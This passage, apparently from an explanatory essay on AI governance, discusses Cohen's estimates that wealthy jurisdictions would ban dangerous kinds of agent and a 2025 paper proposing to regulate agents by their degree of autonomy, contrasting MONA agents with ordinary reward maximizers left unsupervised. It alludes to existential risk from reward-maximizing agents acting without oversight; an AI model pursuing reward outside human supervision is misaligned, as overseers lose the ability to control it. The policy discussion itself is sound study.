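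Such a ban would need to apply almost everywhere, because one group could build the agent that everyone else had agreed to avoid. Cohen had earlier given a 30% chance that all the relevant wealthy jurisdictions would outlaw dangerous kinds of agent, and a 20% chance that governments would prevent their creation. These estimates, which he published after his 2022 paper, were deliberately optimistic.

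*Position*, the 2025 paper on autonomous action sequences, also warns of existential risk, but proposes regulating agents by how far they act on their own instead of by the computing power used to train them. Autonomy would be easier to observe than an agent's motives. But the rule might treat a MONA agent and an ordinary reward maximizer alike if both ran the shop for a year without supervision. To tell them apart, a regulator would have to examine how the developers trained them.
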